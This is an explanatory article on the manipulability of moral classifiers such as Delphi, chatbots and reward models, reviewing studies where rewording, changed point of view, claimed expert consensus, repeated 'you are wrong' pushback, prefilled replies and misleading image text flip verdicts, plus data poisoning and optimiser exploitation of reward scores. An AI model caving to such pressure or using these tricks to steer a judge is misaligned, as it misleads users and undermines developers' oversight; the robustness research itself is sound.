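# Manipulable moral classifiers: how learned moral judgement can be swayed, and when it is still useful

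## What moral-judgement systems learn and how they can be manipulated

A moral classifier is a trained model that takes a description of an action or situation and returns a moral label or score. Delphi, for example, returns "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI put it online in 2021. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports more than four million queries from the public. This work is part of machine ethics, the study of whether and how software can take moral considerations into account.

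Moral classifiers make mistakes, as all trained models do. People can exploit some of these mistakes to get the verdict they want without changing anything morally relevant about the case. A classifier's manipulability is the degree to which people can do this. A highly manipulable classifier may still be worth using for some jobs.

### How Delphi works

Delphi starts from Google's T5-11B, a pretrained language model that learned to predict missing words by training on a very large amount of text. It has 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Some of the same researchers had already trained T5-11B further on commonsense questions to produce a model called UNICORN, and they built Delphi on that. They reasoned that moral judgement needs ordinary knowledge, since nobody can say whether a child may touch a live socket with a coin without knowing what electricity does. The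 extra training made little difference. Delphi sorted actions into bad and not bad with 93.5% accuracy when built on UNICORN and 93.3% when built directly on T5-11B.

The moral content comes from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million labelled examples that the team assembled from five existing datasets.

| Source | What it holds | Examples in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote about everyday situations | 1,449,134 |
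| Moral Stories | Short stories with a moral and an immoral course of action | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Pairs of situations, compared for acceptability | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Online posts, labelled for offensive or lewd content | 28,242 |
| ETHICS (commonsense part) | Short scenarios chosen to be uncontroversial | 20,948 |

Social Chemistry supplies about 87% of the Norm Bank's 1.7 million examples. Its situations come from two Reddit forums (including one where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel), the advice column *Dear Abby* and a corpus of five-sentence stories. It holds 292,000 rules of thumb, so each accounts for an average of about five Norm Bank examples. The team used templates to generate these examples, turning a rule into a question, attaching the situation that had prompted it, or reversing the judgement and labelling the reversed statement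 as one to reject. The Norm Bank therefore contains far fewer separate human judgements than examples.

Delphi has two main modes. In yes/no mode, it takes a statement such as "women cannot be scientists" and returns agreement or disagreement with a short text ("no, women can"). In free-form mode, it takes an action and classifies it as positive, discretionary (a matter of personal choice) or negative, also with a short text. For example, it returns "it's irresponsible" for "Driving your friend to the airport without bringing your license".

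Each training step shows the model an example, compares its output with the label, and adjusts its parameters to make the label more probable. The team ran up to 400,000 of these steps over about three days. No step contains a moral rule. If certain words tend to appear with approval in the examples, the model can learn to count them towards approval regardless of their role in the sentence, and most manipulation by wording depends on this.

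### What the 92.8% measures

The peer-reviewed paper *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi's predictions match crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time on examples held out from training. In the preprint's fuller results, however, 92.8% is the average of two human ratings, 91.2% for free-form answers and 94.3% for yes/no answers. Three crowdworkers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. This test is looser than matching a label because two different answers can both be plausible.

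The stricter scores depend on how many classes are used. With three classes, Delphi matches the free-form label 80.4% of the time. If positive and discretionary count as one class, the figure rises to 93.5% with no change to the model. Merging them is defensible because the line between "good" and "up to you" is blurry (the preprint's example is eating apples). In the two-class version, always choosing the more common class would score 66.1%.

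So the headline number measures agreement with particular people about particular kinds of case. Jiang and colleagues say the Norm Bank's labellers were primarily educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. The held-out cases came from the same datasets and templates as the training cases. Accuracy was 88.7% on 259 situations that the researchers wrote themselves by adding context step by step to simple actions. That is still good, but some members of the public who used the demo tried much harder to trick the system than the researchers did.

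Delphi scored 92.8%, while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 60.2% with no worked examples in its prompt and 82.8% with thirty. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 79.5% with none. Delphi's 92.8% averages plausibility ratings and GPT-3's 60.2% averages label matches, so the two are not quite comparable. On label matches, Delphi would score about 96%. Thirty examples lifted GPT-3 above GPT-4 without any, which suggests that part of the gap between Delphi and the general models came from unfamiliarity with the Norm Bank's labelling conventions. The results support the claim that, from 2020 to 2023, training on moral examples gave a smaller model an advantage over larger general ones on this test, but they don't show how current models would do.

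### Chatbots and reward models

Few people now consult a dedicated program like Delphi, but a general chatbot acts as a moral classifier whenever a user describes a quarrel and asks who was in the wrong. Jiang and colleagues note that millions of people already use chatbots as decision aids. Unlike Delphi, a chatbot has no fixed list of labels and can hold a conversation, so the user can object to the verdict and ask again.

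A reward model does similar work out of public view. Developers typically train one on people's choices between pairs of outputs, so that it can give any output a score predicting how much people would like it. They then train another model to produce outputs with higher scores. Where people's choices reflected honesty or harm, the score is partly a moral one. The reward model may produce millions of scores during one training run, and hardly anyone reads them individually.

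Most of the detailed evidence on construction concerns Delphi, and we shouldn't assume that its error rates apply to either of these. The tendency of learned judgement to follow surface features is more likely to apply.

### Descriptive and normative judgement

"People think abandoning babies is bad" is a descriptive judgement, a prediction of what some group would say, while "Abandoning babies is bad" is a normative judgement, a claim about what is right. What a group thinks is right can differ from what is right. Jiang and colleagues point out that smoking in enclosed spaces was once normal behaviour in much of the world, even though it was harmful.

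Delphi's makers call it a descriptive system and trace the approach to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 collecting many people's judgements of particular cases and looking for the patterns behind them. Talat and colleagues (2021) reply in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that a system which derives general principles from individual judgements is doing normative ethics, even if its makers call it descriptive. They also object to mixing conflicting opinions. A system that gives a verdict has to take a position where a description could record the disagreement.

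Jiang and colleagues respond that Delphi's outputs should be read like the results of the World Values Survey, which has published the moral opinions of thousands of people since 1981 without endorsing them. In their view, anyone who wants to treat a common opinion as correct needs a further argument. On conflicting inputs, they note that moral philosophers routinely start from contradictory intuitions and work towards consistency.

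The second reply seems right, but the survey comparison is weaker than it looks. A survey reports who was asked and how their answers divided, whereas Delphi returns "it's rude" without saying whose opinion that is or how many people shared it. Many readers will not supply that context themselves. The team also says it made some choices on normative grounds, including the data on offensive posts partly to reduce racism and sexism in the answers. "Descriptive" is a fair account of what the training aims at, but not of how the output looks to a user.

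The distinction also affects what counts as a successful manipulation. If a flattering description of a fraud would also win over most annotators, a system that predicts their approval is descriptively correct, but someone has still got a fraud approved. Better prediction of human opinion cannot remove weaknesses that the system shares with people.

### Error, bias and manipulability

A wrong verdict can come from random error, bias or manipulability. Random error has no useful pattern. Delphi accepted practising the drums at 12:00 and at 12:15 but called it rude at 12:30, which looks like random error. Bias is a consistent lean in one direction across a class of cases, such as Delphi's more frequent failure to affirm the rights of poor people, and it does harm even if nobody exploits it. Manipulability is how far a person can steer the verdict by choosing the input, and average accuracy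 is a very poor measure of it.

A classifier can be very accurate and still be easy to manipulate. Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 cases, half of them wrongful. It approves anything containing the words "on a sunny morning" and judges every other case correctly. Ten test cases contain the phrase and four of those are wrongful, so the classifier makes four mistakes and scores 99.6%. But anyone who has noticed the quirk can add the phrase to any of the 496 wrongful cases that the classifier condemns, and it will approve them. The flip rate, the share of cases whose verdict changes after a given edit, is 100% for those 496 cases. The test missed this because it sampled cases as they happened to come, whereas a manipulator would add the phrase deliberately.

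Delphi had quirks of roughly this sort. Jiang and colleagues report that it condemned killing a bear, and killing a cute bear, but got the verdict wrong for an ugly one. It also called genocide wrong, but okay "if it creates jobs". The genocide case is a less clear example, because creating jobs is morally relevant and might change the verdict on some lesser act. Deciding whether an edit has left the morally relevant facts unchanged is itself a moral judgement, and any measurement of manipulability depends on somebody making it.

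Many chatbots choose their words partly by chance, so they can give different verdicts on the same question. The share of verdicts that change when the same unedited case is judged again is called the noise floor, and the flip rate for edited cases means little until it is compared with this figure. People can also exploit the randomness by asking repeatedly. If a system wrongly approves a given act 8% of the time, independently on each attempt, a person who keeps asking will need an average of 12.5 tries to get approval.

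### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

A miss is a wrongful case that the classifier labels acceptable, and a false alarm is an acceptable case that it labels wrongful. Accuracy counts both as errors without distinguishing them. Many classifiers first score how wrongful a case seems, say from 0 to 1, and label it wrongful if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold gives fewer misses and more false alarms.

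In another invented example, 100 of 1,000 cases are wrongful. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier makes 10 misses and 45 false alarms, and is 94.5% accurate. With a threshold of 0.2, it makes 2 misses and 180 false alarms, and accuracy falls to 81.8%. The less accurate setting avoids 8 misses but adds 135 false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than about 17 times as bad as a false alarm. That could easily be true for a filter that only sends doubtful cases to a human reader, but it probably isn't for a system that punishes people automatically.

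Manipulation strengthens the case for a stricter threshold. Suppose people with something to hide find a wording that lowers the score of every wrongful case by 0.3. At the threshold of 0.2, the system now also misses wrongful cases that used to score between 0.2 and 0.5, and misses rise from 2 to 10. At 0.5, it misses every wrongful case that used to score below 0.8, which might be 40 cases. The 0.2 threshold now avoids 30 misses for the same 135 false alarms, so it is worth using once a miss is four and a half times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold chosen on honest cases is thus too lenient for dishonest ones, and the people harmed by tightening it are mostly those whose conduct was acceptable.

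### Three routes to a changed verdict

The easiest way to change a system's verdict is to change how the case is described. A manipulator needs only access to the input, and can add an excuse, drop a detail or pick a softer verb, then check the new verdict.

Changing the training data takes more access but does more lasting damage, because an altered example can affect every later user. The manipulator has to get text or labels into the collection before training, which is plausible. For a revised version, Delphi+, the team took 78,131 queries from those the public had typed into the demo and asked annotators to correct the answers. The annotators were a safeguard, but the public had partly determined which questions were included.

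An optimiser can exploit a moral classifier's mistakes without anyone intending it. Here, an optimiser means any procedure that tries many outputs and favours those that score best, as happens when a reward model guides another model's training. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. If the classifier scores a bad output highly, the optimiser will tend to favour that output, and it can try far more variations than a person could.

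Whether a classifier with these weaknesses is useful depends on the task, who supplies the cases, and what the alternative is. Jiang and colleagues reject using Delphi as a source of moral advice but defend using it as a component in other software, such as hate speech detectors. People try every day to fool a classifier that screens posts on a public forum, but nobody is trying to fool one that sorts an archive of old letters. The alternative to a classifier may be a careful human reader, a list of banned words, or no check at all.

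## How wording and social pressure change a verdict

Soon after Delphi's public demo went online in 2021, users found phrases that changed its verdict on an act without changing who the act would hurt. Adding "if I really want to" could change the verdict from wrong to acceptable, and adding "without apologizing" could get a harmless act classified as rude.

These tricks probably exploit Delphi's tendency to count words towards a label regardless of their role in the sentence. People rarely mention a missing apology unless somebody owed one, so "without apologizing" mostly appears in accounts of bad behaviour. "If I really want to" tends to appear beside matters of taste, such as a haircut. Learning these associations improves a model's predictions on ordinary text. But if a user adds "without apologizing" to a description of feeding the cat, the model may still count the phrase as a sign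 of wrongdoing.

A cue in the wording can outweigh the act being judged. Suppose a very simple classifier gives each phrase a weight, adds the weights and approves whenever the total is above zero. If "stealing a bicycle" has a weight of −2 and "if I really want to" has a weight of +3, the total is +1 and the classifier approves the theft. Delphi combines words in more complicated ways, but a strong cue can change its verdict too.

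### Tests that separate a cue from its cause

Ordinary tests rarely catch this problem, because the cue and its usual cause appear together in the test cases too. One remedy is adversarial filtering, which picks the hard cases out of an existing dataset. Researchers train fairly weak models on part of the data, have them predict the rest, and keep the cases the models get wrong. Weak models depend heavily on surface cues, so filtering removes many of the cases that a cue alone would solve.

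Hendrycks and colleagues built the Hard Test in ETHICS, one of the datasets behind Delphi's training, using adversarial filtering, which selects cases that weak models miss. RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, scored 90.4% on the ordinary test of commonsense morality and 63.4% on the hard one, where guessing would score about 50%. Part of that fall comes from the selection, because the selected cases are more likely to be ambiguous or mislabelled, and a model similar to those used for filtering will tend to miss the same ones.

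Contrast sets are more direct. A researcher changes a few words in a case, either so that the right label changes or so that it stays the same, and checks whether the classifier's verdict does the same. A good contrast set needs both kinds of edit, because a classifier that ignored every edit would look perfectly stable if tested only on edits that keep the label the same.

In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) built contrast sets from the first 333 rows of Moral Stories, another of Delphi's sources. A classifier trained on that dataset had scored 99.8% on the original test. Edits that changed the right label, some only three to five words long, cut its accuracy to as low as 51%, which means it kept its old answer in about half of those cases. Loaded language that didn't change the events, such as a remark that the person "behaved morally", cut accuracy to 77%.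 Attaching a misleading social norm to the case (98.8%) and swapping names and genders both had almost no effect.

Fitzgerald accepts that some of his loaded rewordings might change a human reader's label too, so the 77% probably overstates the classifier's error. The 51% is stronger evidence of error, provided that he labelled the altered cases correctly.

More recent chatbots do much better on small edits. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on ETHICS-Contrast, a set of 200 pairs in which half the edits change the right label. In one pair, somebody puts shampoo in a woman's coffee, and the edit changes the shampoo to sugar. With the three prompting styles that held up best, out of ten tested, GPT-4.1 lost about 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points of accuracy on the edited cases, while Gemini and DeepSeek lost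 about 2 to 5. The two styles that took the model through several stages of reflection were less reliable on small edits.

The two contrast sets use different cases and editors, so the losses aren't directly comparable. Still, a drop of a few points is so much smaller than a drop to 51% that general chatbots have very likely improved at following short factual changes. They have more trouble with longer stories, where the right answer is less obvious.

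### Retelling the same quarrel

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. All the posts dated from January to March 2025, which reduced the chance that the models had seen them in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways. Four other models then judged every version, producing 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts. A model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or it could decline to give a verdict.

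Three of the rewrites were surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed an irrelevant detail such as the weather, or added one. Two changed the point of view. One kept the first person but replaced the forum's slang with a plain "Am I at fault?", and the other retold the story in the third person about "the main person". The remaining six were persuasion edits, which added or changed a line to push the blame one way. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and judged that all of them preserved the core conflict.

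A flip here is a verdict on a rewritten post that differs from the model's most common verdict in three readings of the original. The noise floor is the share of original posts that did not get the same verdict in all three readings.

| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
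| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Changing the point of view flipped about a quarter of verdicts. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. The third-person version flipped more verdicts (27.3%) than the plain first-person version (21.3%). Both tended to shift blame from a single person to everyone or no one.

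Many of these changes would matter to the person asking. Across all eleven edits, 58% of flips changed whether the narrator was to blame, and the rest changed only the blame assigned to other people. The share of flips that changed the narrator's blame was 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen.

The point-of-view figure may measure more than the effect of storytelling. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe evaluation prompts tailored to each format, so a model judging a third-person story may also have received slightly different instructions. Changing the instructions alone flips many verdicts. That could help explain why removing a forum's slang, which seems a minor edit, had such a large effect.

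### Comparing a flip rate with the noise floor

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond noise, because the average flip rate of 7.5% lies within the models' noise floors of roughly 4% to 13%. But each model needs comparing with its own floor, and GPT-4.1 and Claude both flipped more often than theirs. The two measures also differ in a way that makes the floor too high. The floor counts any disagreement among three verdicts, while a flip compares a single new verdict with the majority of three.

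Suppose a model judges 1,000 cases. For each of 900 cases, it gives the same verdict every time. For each of the other 100, it gives one verdict 80% of the time and another 20% of the time.

If the model judges each case three times, all three verdicts agree in 52 of the 100 wavering cases (0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52). The other 48 count towards the noise floor, which is 4.8% of the 1,000 cases.

Now the model judges each unedited case once more, and we compare the new verdict with the majority of the first three. That majority matches the model's usual verdict 89.6% of the time, so the new verdict differs from it in about 26 of the wavering cases (0.896 × 0.2 + 0.104 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26). An edit with no effect would therefore give a flip rate of about 2.6%. An edit that changed another 2% of verdicts would give 4.6%, and anyone who compared that with the 4.8% floor would wrongly dismiss it as noise.

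For cases that waver between two verdicts, the fair floor is between one third and two thirds of the floor from three readings. That puts it between 1.3% and 2.6% for GPT-4.1, 2.1% and 4.1% for Claude, and 3.3% and 6.5% for Qwen. All three models flipped on more than 7% of surface edits, which is above their ranges. Only DeepSeek's flip rate, 8.2%, falls within its range of 4.5% to 8.9%. So trivial edits probably changed some verdicts in at least three of the four models, raising the flip rate by between one and six percentage points. The effect of point of view is far above the floor on either calculation.

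Even when the flip rate is small, someone willing to try several edits can often get a different verdict. For 41% of dilemmas, at least one surface edit changed a verdict. The changes had no consistent direction, so this person would have to keep trying edits until one produced the verdict they wanted.

### Which verdicts flip

A model's inconsistency on a dilemma helps predict whether its verdict will flip. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had each model judge each of 200 unedited dilemmas fifteen times and measured the spread of verdicts with normalised entropy, −(Σ p log p) / log 5, where p is the share of readings that gave each of the five verdicts. The result is 0 if all the readings agree and 1 if they divide evenly among the five verdicts. Ten readings with one verdict and five with another give about 0.4.

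The fitted models predict that an edit will flip the verdict 15% to 25% of the time at an entropy of 0.05, and 35% to 55% of the time at 0.4. The strength of this relationship is less certain, since the reported correlations are 0.37 to 0.71 in the abstract but 0.23 to 0.49 in the main text. The lower figures are safer to use because they come from a stricter method, which measured entropy and flips on separate readings. Repeating the question therefore helps find fragile cases, but it won't find all of them. GPT-4.1 had the weakest correlation and was also the most consistent model, so it could give the same answer fifteen times and still change it after an edit.

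Verdicts that blamed no one or everyone flipped most often, and verdicts that blamed the other party flipped least. The exact rates are doubtful. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give the rate for "no one" as 54.0% in one place and 30.2% in another, and their rates for the separate verdicts imply an overall flip rate of at least about 18%, not the 12.4% they report. The ranking is still plausible, because a verdict is easier to change when nobody clearly did wrong than when there is an obvious culprit.

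### Persuasion that backfires

Lines in which the narrator insisted on being right, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", increased the share of verdicts blaming the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Self-criticism and admitting to a pattern of similar behaviour also increased blame. The largest shift, 4.3 points, came from lines reporting that other people thought the narrator was wrong. Among the edits meant to help the narrator, the most effective was a claim that the other party had behaved this way before.

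One post came from a man whose girlfriend gets anxious after drinking caffeine. She asked him to make her a cup of Earl Grey, and he gently tried to dissuade her. Three of the four models blamed no one. After the edit replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with a statement that he wasn't, three of the four blamed him, and Claude called him "paternalistic".

van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. That fits the averages, and it shows that these models don't simply agree with whatever the narrator claims. It doesn't make them safe from manipulation, because a narrator can learn to leave out the self-defence and complain about the other person instead.

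### Changing the question instead of the story

A verdict can also change when the story stays the same. In their main study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva put the instructions in the user's message and asked each model for a verdict followed by an explanation. They then changed one of these choices at a time on 100 unedited posts. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%.

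Across a larger sample of 1,200 original and edited posts, the structured protocols agreed with each other only 67.6% of the time. Their kappa was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Another protocol gave the model the story with no instructions, and a second model sorted the free-form replies into the five verdicts. This changed 55% of verdicts on the unedited posts. In the larger sample, the share blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Some of these changes come from the sorting, since two people who sorted a sample of replies by hand agreed on only 66.1% of them. But they agreed on whether the reply blamed the narrator 88.7% of the time, so the fall in blame is probably real. It is relevant to what chatbots tell people who ask them for advice. Across this protocol and the other two alternatives, models kept the same verdict only 35.7% of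 the time.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that protocol matters more than anything they did to the stories. The samples make that comparison unfair. They chose the 1,200 posts so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common, whereas the most stable verdict, blaming the other party, made up 55.6% of verdicts in the main study. The protocol sample therefore contains more fragile cases, and both edits and reruns would cause more flips there too. The safer conclusion is that rearranging the instructions changes a substantial share of close verdicts.

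Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. Four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, flipped their verdicts 19.4% of the time on the same 1,200 posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that when a model went back to check its conclusion under every protocol, its verdicts agreed across protocols in 37.9% of cases, compared with 76.2% when it never did. The models seem to have checked more on the harder dilemmas, where verdicts were less stable anyway, so checking probably didn't cause the instability.

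### "Should" and "should not"

The four models in the main Reddit study came out between September 2024 and April 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested several newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote 14 dilemmas and gave each one to the models in four grammatical forms, 30 times per form. They started with 26 models, obtained 39,975 usable answers, and dropped three models that too often failed to answer in the required format.

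In one dilemma, a repairman could rob a shop to pay for surgery that may prevent his daughter's permanent disability. The model had to agree or disagree with a proposal about what he should do. Elkins and Chun counted the model as supporting the robbery if it agreed that he should rob the shop or disagreed that he should *not* rob it. The table shows average support for the action across all 14 dilemmas.

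| Form of the proposal | Chinese commercial models | US commercial models | Small open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | 31% | 25% | 29% |
| They should not do it | 27% | 40% | 80% |
| They should reach the goal even if it means doing it | 34% | 34% | 46% |
| They should not reach the goal if it means doing it | 49% | 61% | 97% |

For each model and dilemma, the Syntactic Variation Index is the highest of the four support rates minus the lowest. It runs from 0 for a model whose support rate is the same in all four forms to 1 for a model that always supports the action in one form and never in another. The average was 0.52. The small open models averaged 0.81, and the US and Chinese commercial groups both averaged 0.36.

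Elkins and Chun suggest that many models in effect overlook the word "not", but their scoring can't establish that. A person who thinks the robbery is permissible but not required can consistently reject both "they should" and "they should not", yet the index counts this as a reversal. The final form is a worse test because it asks for agreement that a parent should not save a daughter, and many people who oppose robbery would hesitate to agree with that.

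A model that answered "disagree" to everything would receive the maximum score of 1. The small open models disagreed with 71%, 80%, 54% and 97% of the proposals in the four forms, so a general tendency to disagree could explain much of their result. Comparing only "should" with "should not" is more informative, though it still has the problem of permissible acts. In that comparison, average support changed by 4 points for the Chinese models, 15 for the US models and 52 for the small open ones.

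Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.1 scored 0.20, where lower is better, but its successor GPT-5.2 scored 0.41. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, and Gemini 3 Flash had the only perfect score, 0.00. Grok 4.1 scored 0.48 without extended reasoning and 0.23 with it, but other model families improved less.

Elkins and Chun attribute the gap between commercial and open models to the effort companies put into alignment, meaning training for desired behaviour. But the open models were also small, all between one and seven billion parameters, so the study can't separate the effect of alignment from that of size.

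### Experts, majorities and moral questions

Someone can also put pressure on a model without changing the case, by claiming that other people have already settled it. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, gave nine models 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two possible answers. They prefaced the questions with notes claiming that experts or a majority favoured one of the answers. The strongest notes cited "award-winning authorities" or a near-unanimous consensus, and none gave reasons. They varied the prompts and the strength, source and direction of the notes, and collected 972,000 responses.

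Kim and Flanigan measured how often a model corrected a wrong answer after a helpful note and how often it abandoned a right answer after a misleading one. Ideally, the first rate would be higher. On factual questions, strong notes led models to correct wrong answers 40.2% of the time and abandon right ones 31.8% of the time. On moral questions, the rates were 36.8% and 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can distinguish good pressure from bad on factual questions but not on moral ones.

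The number of responses makes this conclusion look much more secure than it is. Before the models saw any note, their answers to the moral questions matched the benchmark's labels only 50.3% of the time, about what guessing would produce. GPT-4o, the strongest model, scored 48.6%. In *ProMoral-Bench*, by contrast, GPT-4.1 reached 96% on ETHICS, the dataset from which Kim and Flanigan took their moral questions. GPT-4.1 is a later model, and the 96% is for commonsense cases only, while Kim and Flanigan also used questions on justice, duty and virtue. Even so, the gap is large enough that something may have gone wrong when they converted the cases into two-option questions.

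Near-chance accuracy could produce the main result by itself. The helpful and misleading notes both push a model towards the option it didn't choose. If the model's first answers are unrelated to the labels, its "right" and "wrong" answers are two random halves of the same set, and a note should move both halves equally often. Kim and Flanigan restricted the analysis to questions on which at least seven of the nine models agreed, but this doesn't fix the problem, because models can agree on answers that are unrelated to the labels.

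Unsupported claims change models' moral answers, regardless of which answers are labelled "right". GPT-4o changed 13.1% of its "right" moral answers when given a strong misleading note, and GPT-4o-mini changed 68.2%. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning raised GPT-4o's figure to 34.1%. A different prompt told the models not to conform to outside opinion unless the evidence supported it. This reduced harmful changes from 37.1% to 16.3% on average, but it reduced corrections by nearly as much, from 36.8% to 17.2%.

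Larger models resisted better in some comparisons. Llama-3.1-70B changed 10.4% of its "right" moral answers, while the 8B version changed 38.2%. But Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the study, changed only 11.5%. Across all nine models, Kim and Flanigan found no relation between capability and resistance on moral questions, although more capable models resisted misleading notes better on factual ones.

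### Persistent users and misleading pictures

An attacker can also argue with a model over several turns, or give a morally trained agent a persona to play. In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried arguing and four other methods on 23 vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. The models judged scenes from a benchmark covering 13 moral topics, such as harm and fairness. Liu and colleagues used settings that remove randomness from the answers, so random variation between runs should explain very few of the changed verdicts.

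The attacks flipped 40.3% of verdicts on average. Simple icons on the picture, such as a green tick or a red cross, flipped about 12%. Misleading text inside the picture flipped about 25%, and similar text in the prompt about 42%. Repeatedly telling the model that it was wrong flipped about 59%. The most effective method, which flipped about 63%, was to begin the model's reply for it with words that contradicted its real verdict.

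The two highest figures need some care. In one attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer, so a model that merely continues it consistently counts as having flipped. Users of ordinary chat services often lack the access this attack needs. For repeated denial, Liu and colleagues counted a flip if the verdict changed at any point in up to five rounds, so a model had several chances to fail. This measures how easily someone can get a different verdict, but it doesn't show that the model would stick to it.

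Larger models resist repeated denial better in some model families but not in others. The table gives the flip rate, averaged over three moral domains, for the smallest and largest models that Liu and colleagues tested in each family. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 51% (2B) | 14% (38B) |
| InternVL3.5 | 69% (4B) | 17% (38B) |
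| LLaVA-1.5 | 91% (7B) | 72% (13B) |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 97% (7B) | 17% (34B) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72% (3B) | 88% (32B) |
| Qwen3-VL | 81% (2B) | 71% (30B) |
| Gemma 3 | 78% (4B) | 90% (27B) |

In five of the seven families, the largest model resisted better than the smallest, but the exceptions are large. Resistance didn't always improve steadily with size, and Qwen3-VL did best at 8B (56%) and worse at 30B. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more sycophantic, which would fit Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma but not InternVL. Size made little difference against attacks that used misleading text or icons. Newer versions weren't reliably better either. InternVL3.5 at 8B gave way to denial more often than InternVL3 at the same size (35% against 27%).

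These results cover open models of up to 38 billion parameters, so they don't establish how the largest commercial systems would respond. But they show that a buyer can't infer a model's resistance to pressure from its size or release date.

### When a flip is a fault

A flip counts against a classifier only if the edit gave it no good reason to change its verdict, and some of the edits in these studies arguably gave one. One of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's self-justifying rewrites dropped the line "I felt bad for blowing up", and remorse is relevant to how harshly we judge someone. One of their surface edits removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a discussion of body image, where those details could matter. In the caffeine story, the man's original question suggested that he was open to being wrong, and the edit removed that suggestion.

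Fitzgerald treats an edit as a change of wording only, not of meaning, if two people in court could use the two phrasings to describe the same event. But two true descriptions of the same event can support different conclusions. "Throwing away clothes that could have gone to impoverished children" suggests that donating them would have been easy, while "throwing away children's clothes" does not. In another of his examples, "I blackmail x politician" becomes an offer to help the politician rethink his policies. Even a careful judge who receives only the second version can't know about the threat.

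A better question is whether a careful reader with only the text should draw a different conclusion from the new version. Adding "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" should affect the conclusion because it is evidence about how the narrator behaves, while a change in the weather should not. A true report that most people took the other side is also evidence, though weaker.

The narrator can make these claims up. A classifier that takes them into account is reasoning properly, but it is also easy to manipulate. It should give unsupported claims less weight when the people who supply the cases have a reason to mislead it.

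Changing the stories from first to third person led the models to give fewer verdicts against the narrator and fewer against the other party. A reasonable allowance for bias doesn't seem to be the main explanation. People telling their own story tend to favour themselves, so a sensible judge might trust a neutral retelling more, but that should have produced more verdicts against the other party. Such an allowance may still explain some of the individual changes in verdict.

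The flips that were hardest to justify came from changes that carried little or no information about the case. Moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt gives a judge nothing new to consider, and a user who repeats "you are wrong" without a reason adds very little. The developer usually controls where the instructions go, so flips caused by moving them show unreliability more than manipulation by the user. Still, anyone who can choose between a service that asks for a bare verdict and one that chats freely can exploit this unreliability.

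Stability is not enough, because a classifier that condemned everything would never flip, even when shampoo in a scenario was changed to sugar. A test that rewards only low flip rates will favour classifiers that ignore relevant changes. Elkins and Chun accept that a model could consistently give harmful advice and still score well on their index. Human judgement is not perfectly stable, since framing also changes people's verdicts.

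When thoughtful people would divide evenly over a case, either verdict is defensible, and a flip between them isn't necessarily a mistake. The system still misleads the user if it presents one side as the clear answer, and someone who controls the wording can often determine which side it presents. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that people are most likely to seek advice about such dilemmas.

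## How biased or poisoned training data shape the judge

Flaws in the training data affect every user of a moral classifier. Ordinary decisions about who writes the cases, who labels them and how to treat disagreement can bias the classifier as much as deliberate tampering can.

### From annotator to label

Most of Delphi's training examples come from the rules of thumb in Social Chemistry, such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am". Each rule contains both an act and a judgement, and the same crowdworker usually chose both.

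Only 137 people worked on Social Chemistry, according to the demographic details Jiang and colleagues collected. If all of them wrote rules, they averaged about 2,100 each. Of the 137, 89% were white, 7% were Black, and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. The workers on Moral Stories were 77% white and almost all in the United States, and those who labelled the offensive posts were 82% white. ETHICS and Scruples reported no demographics.

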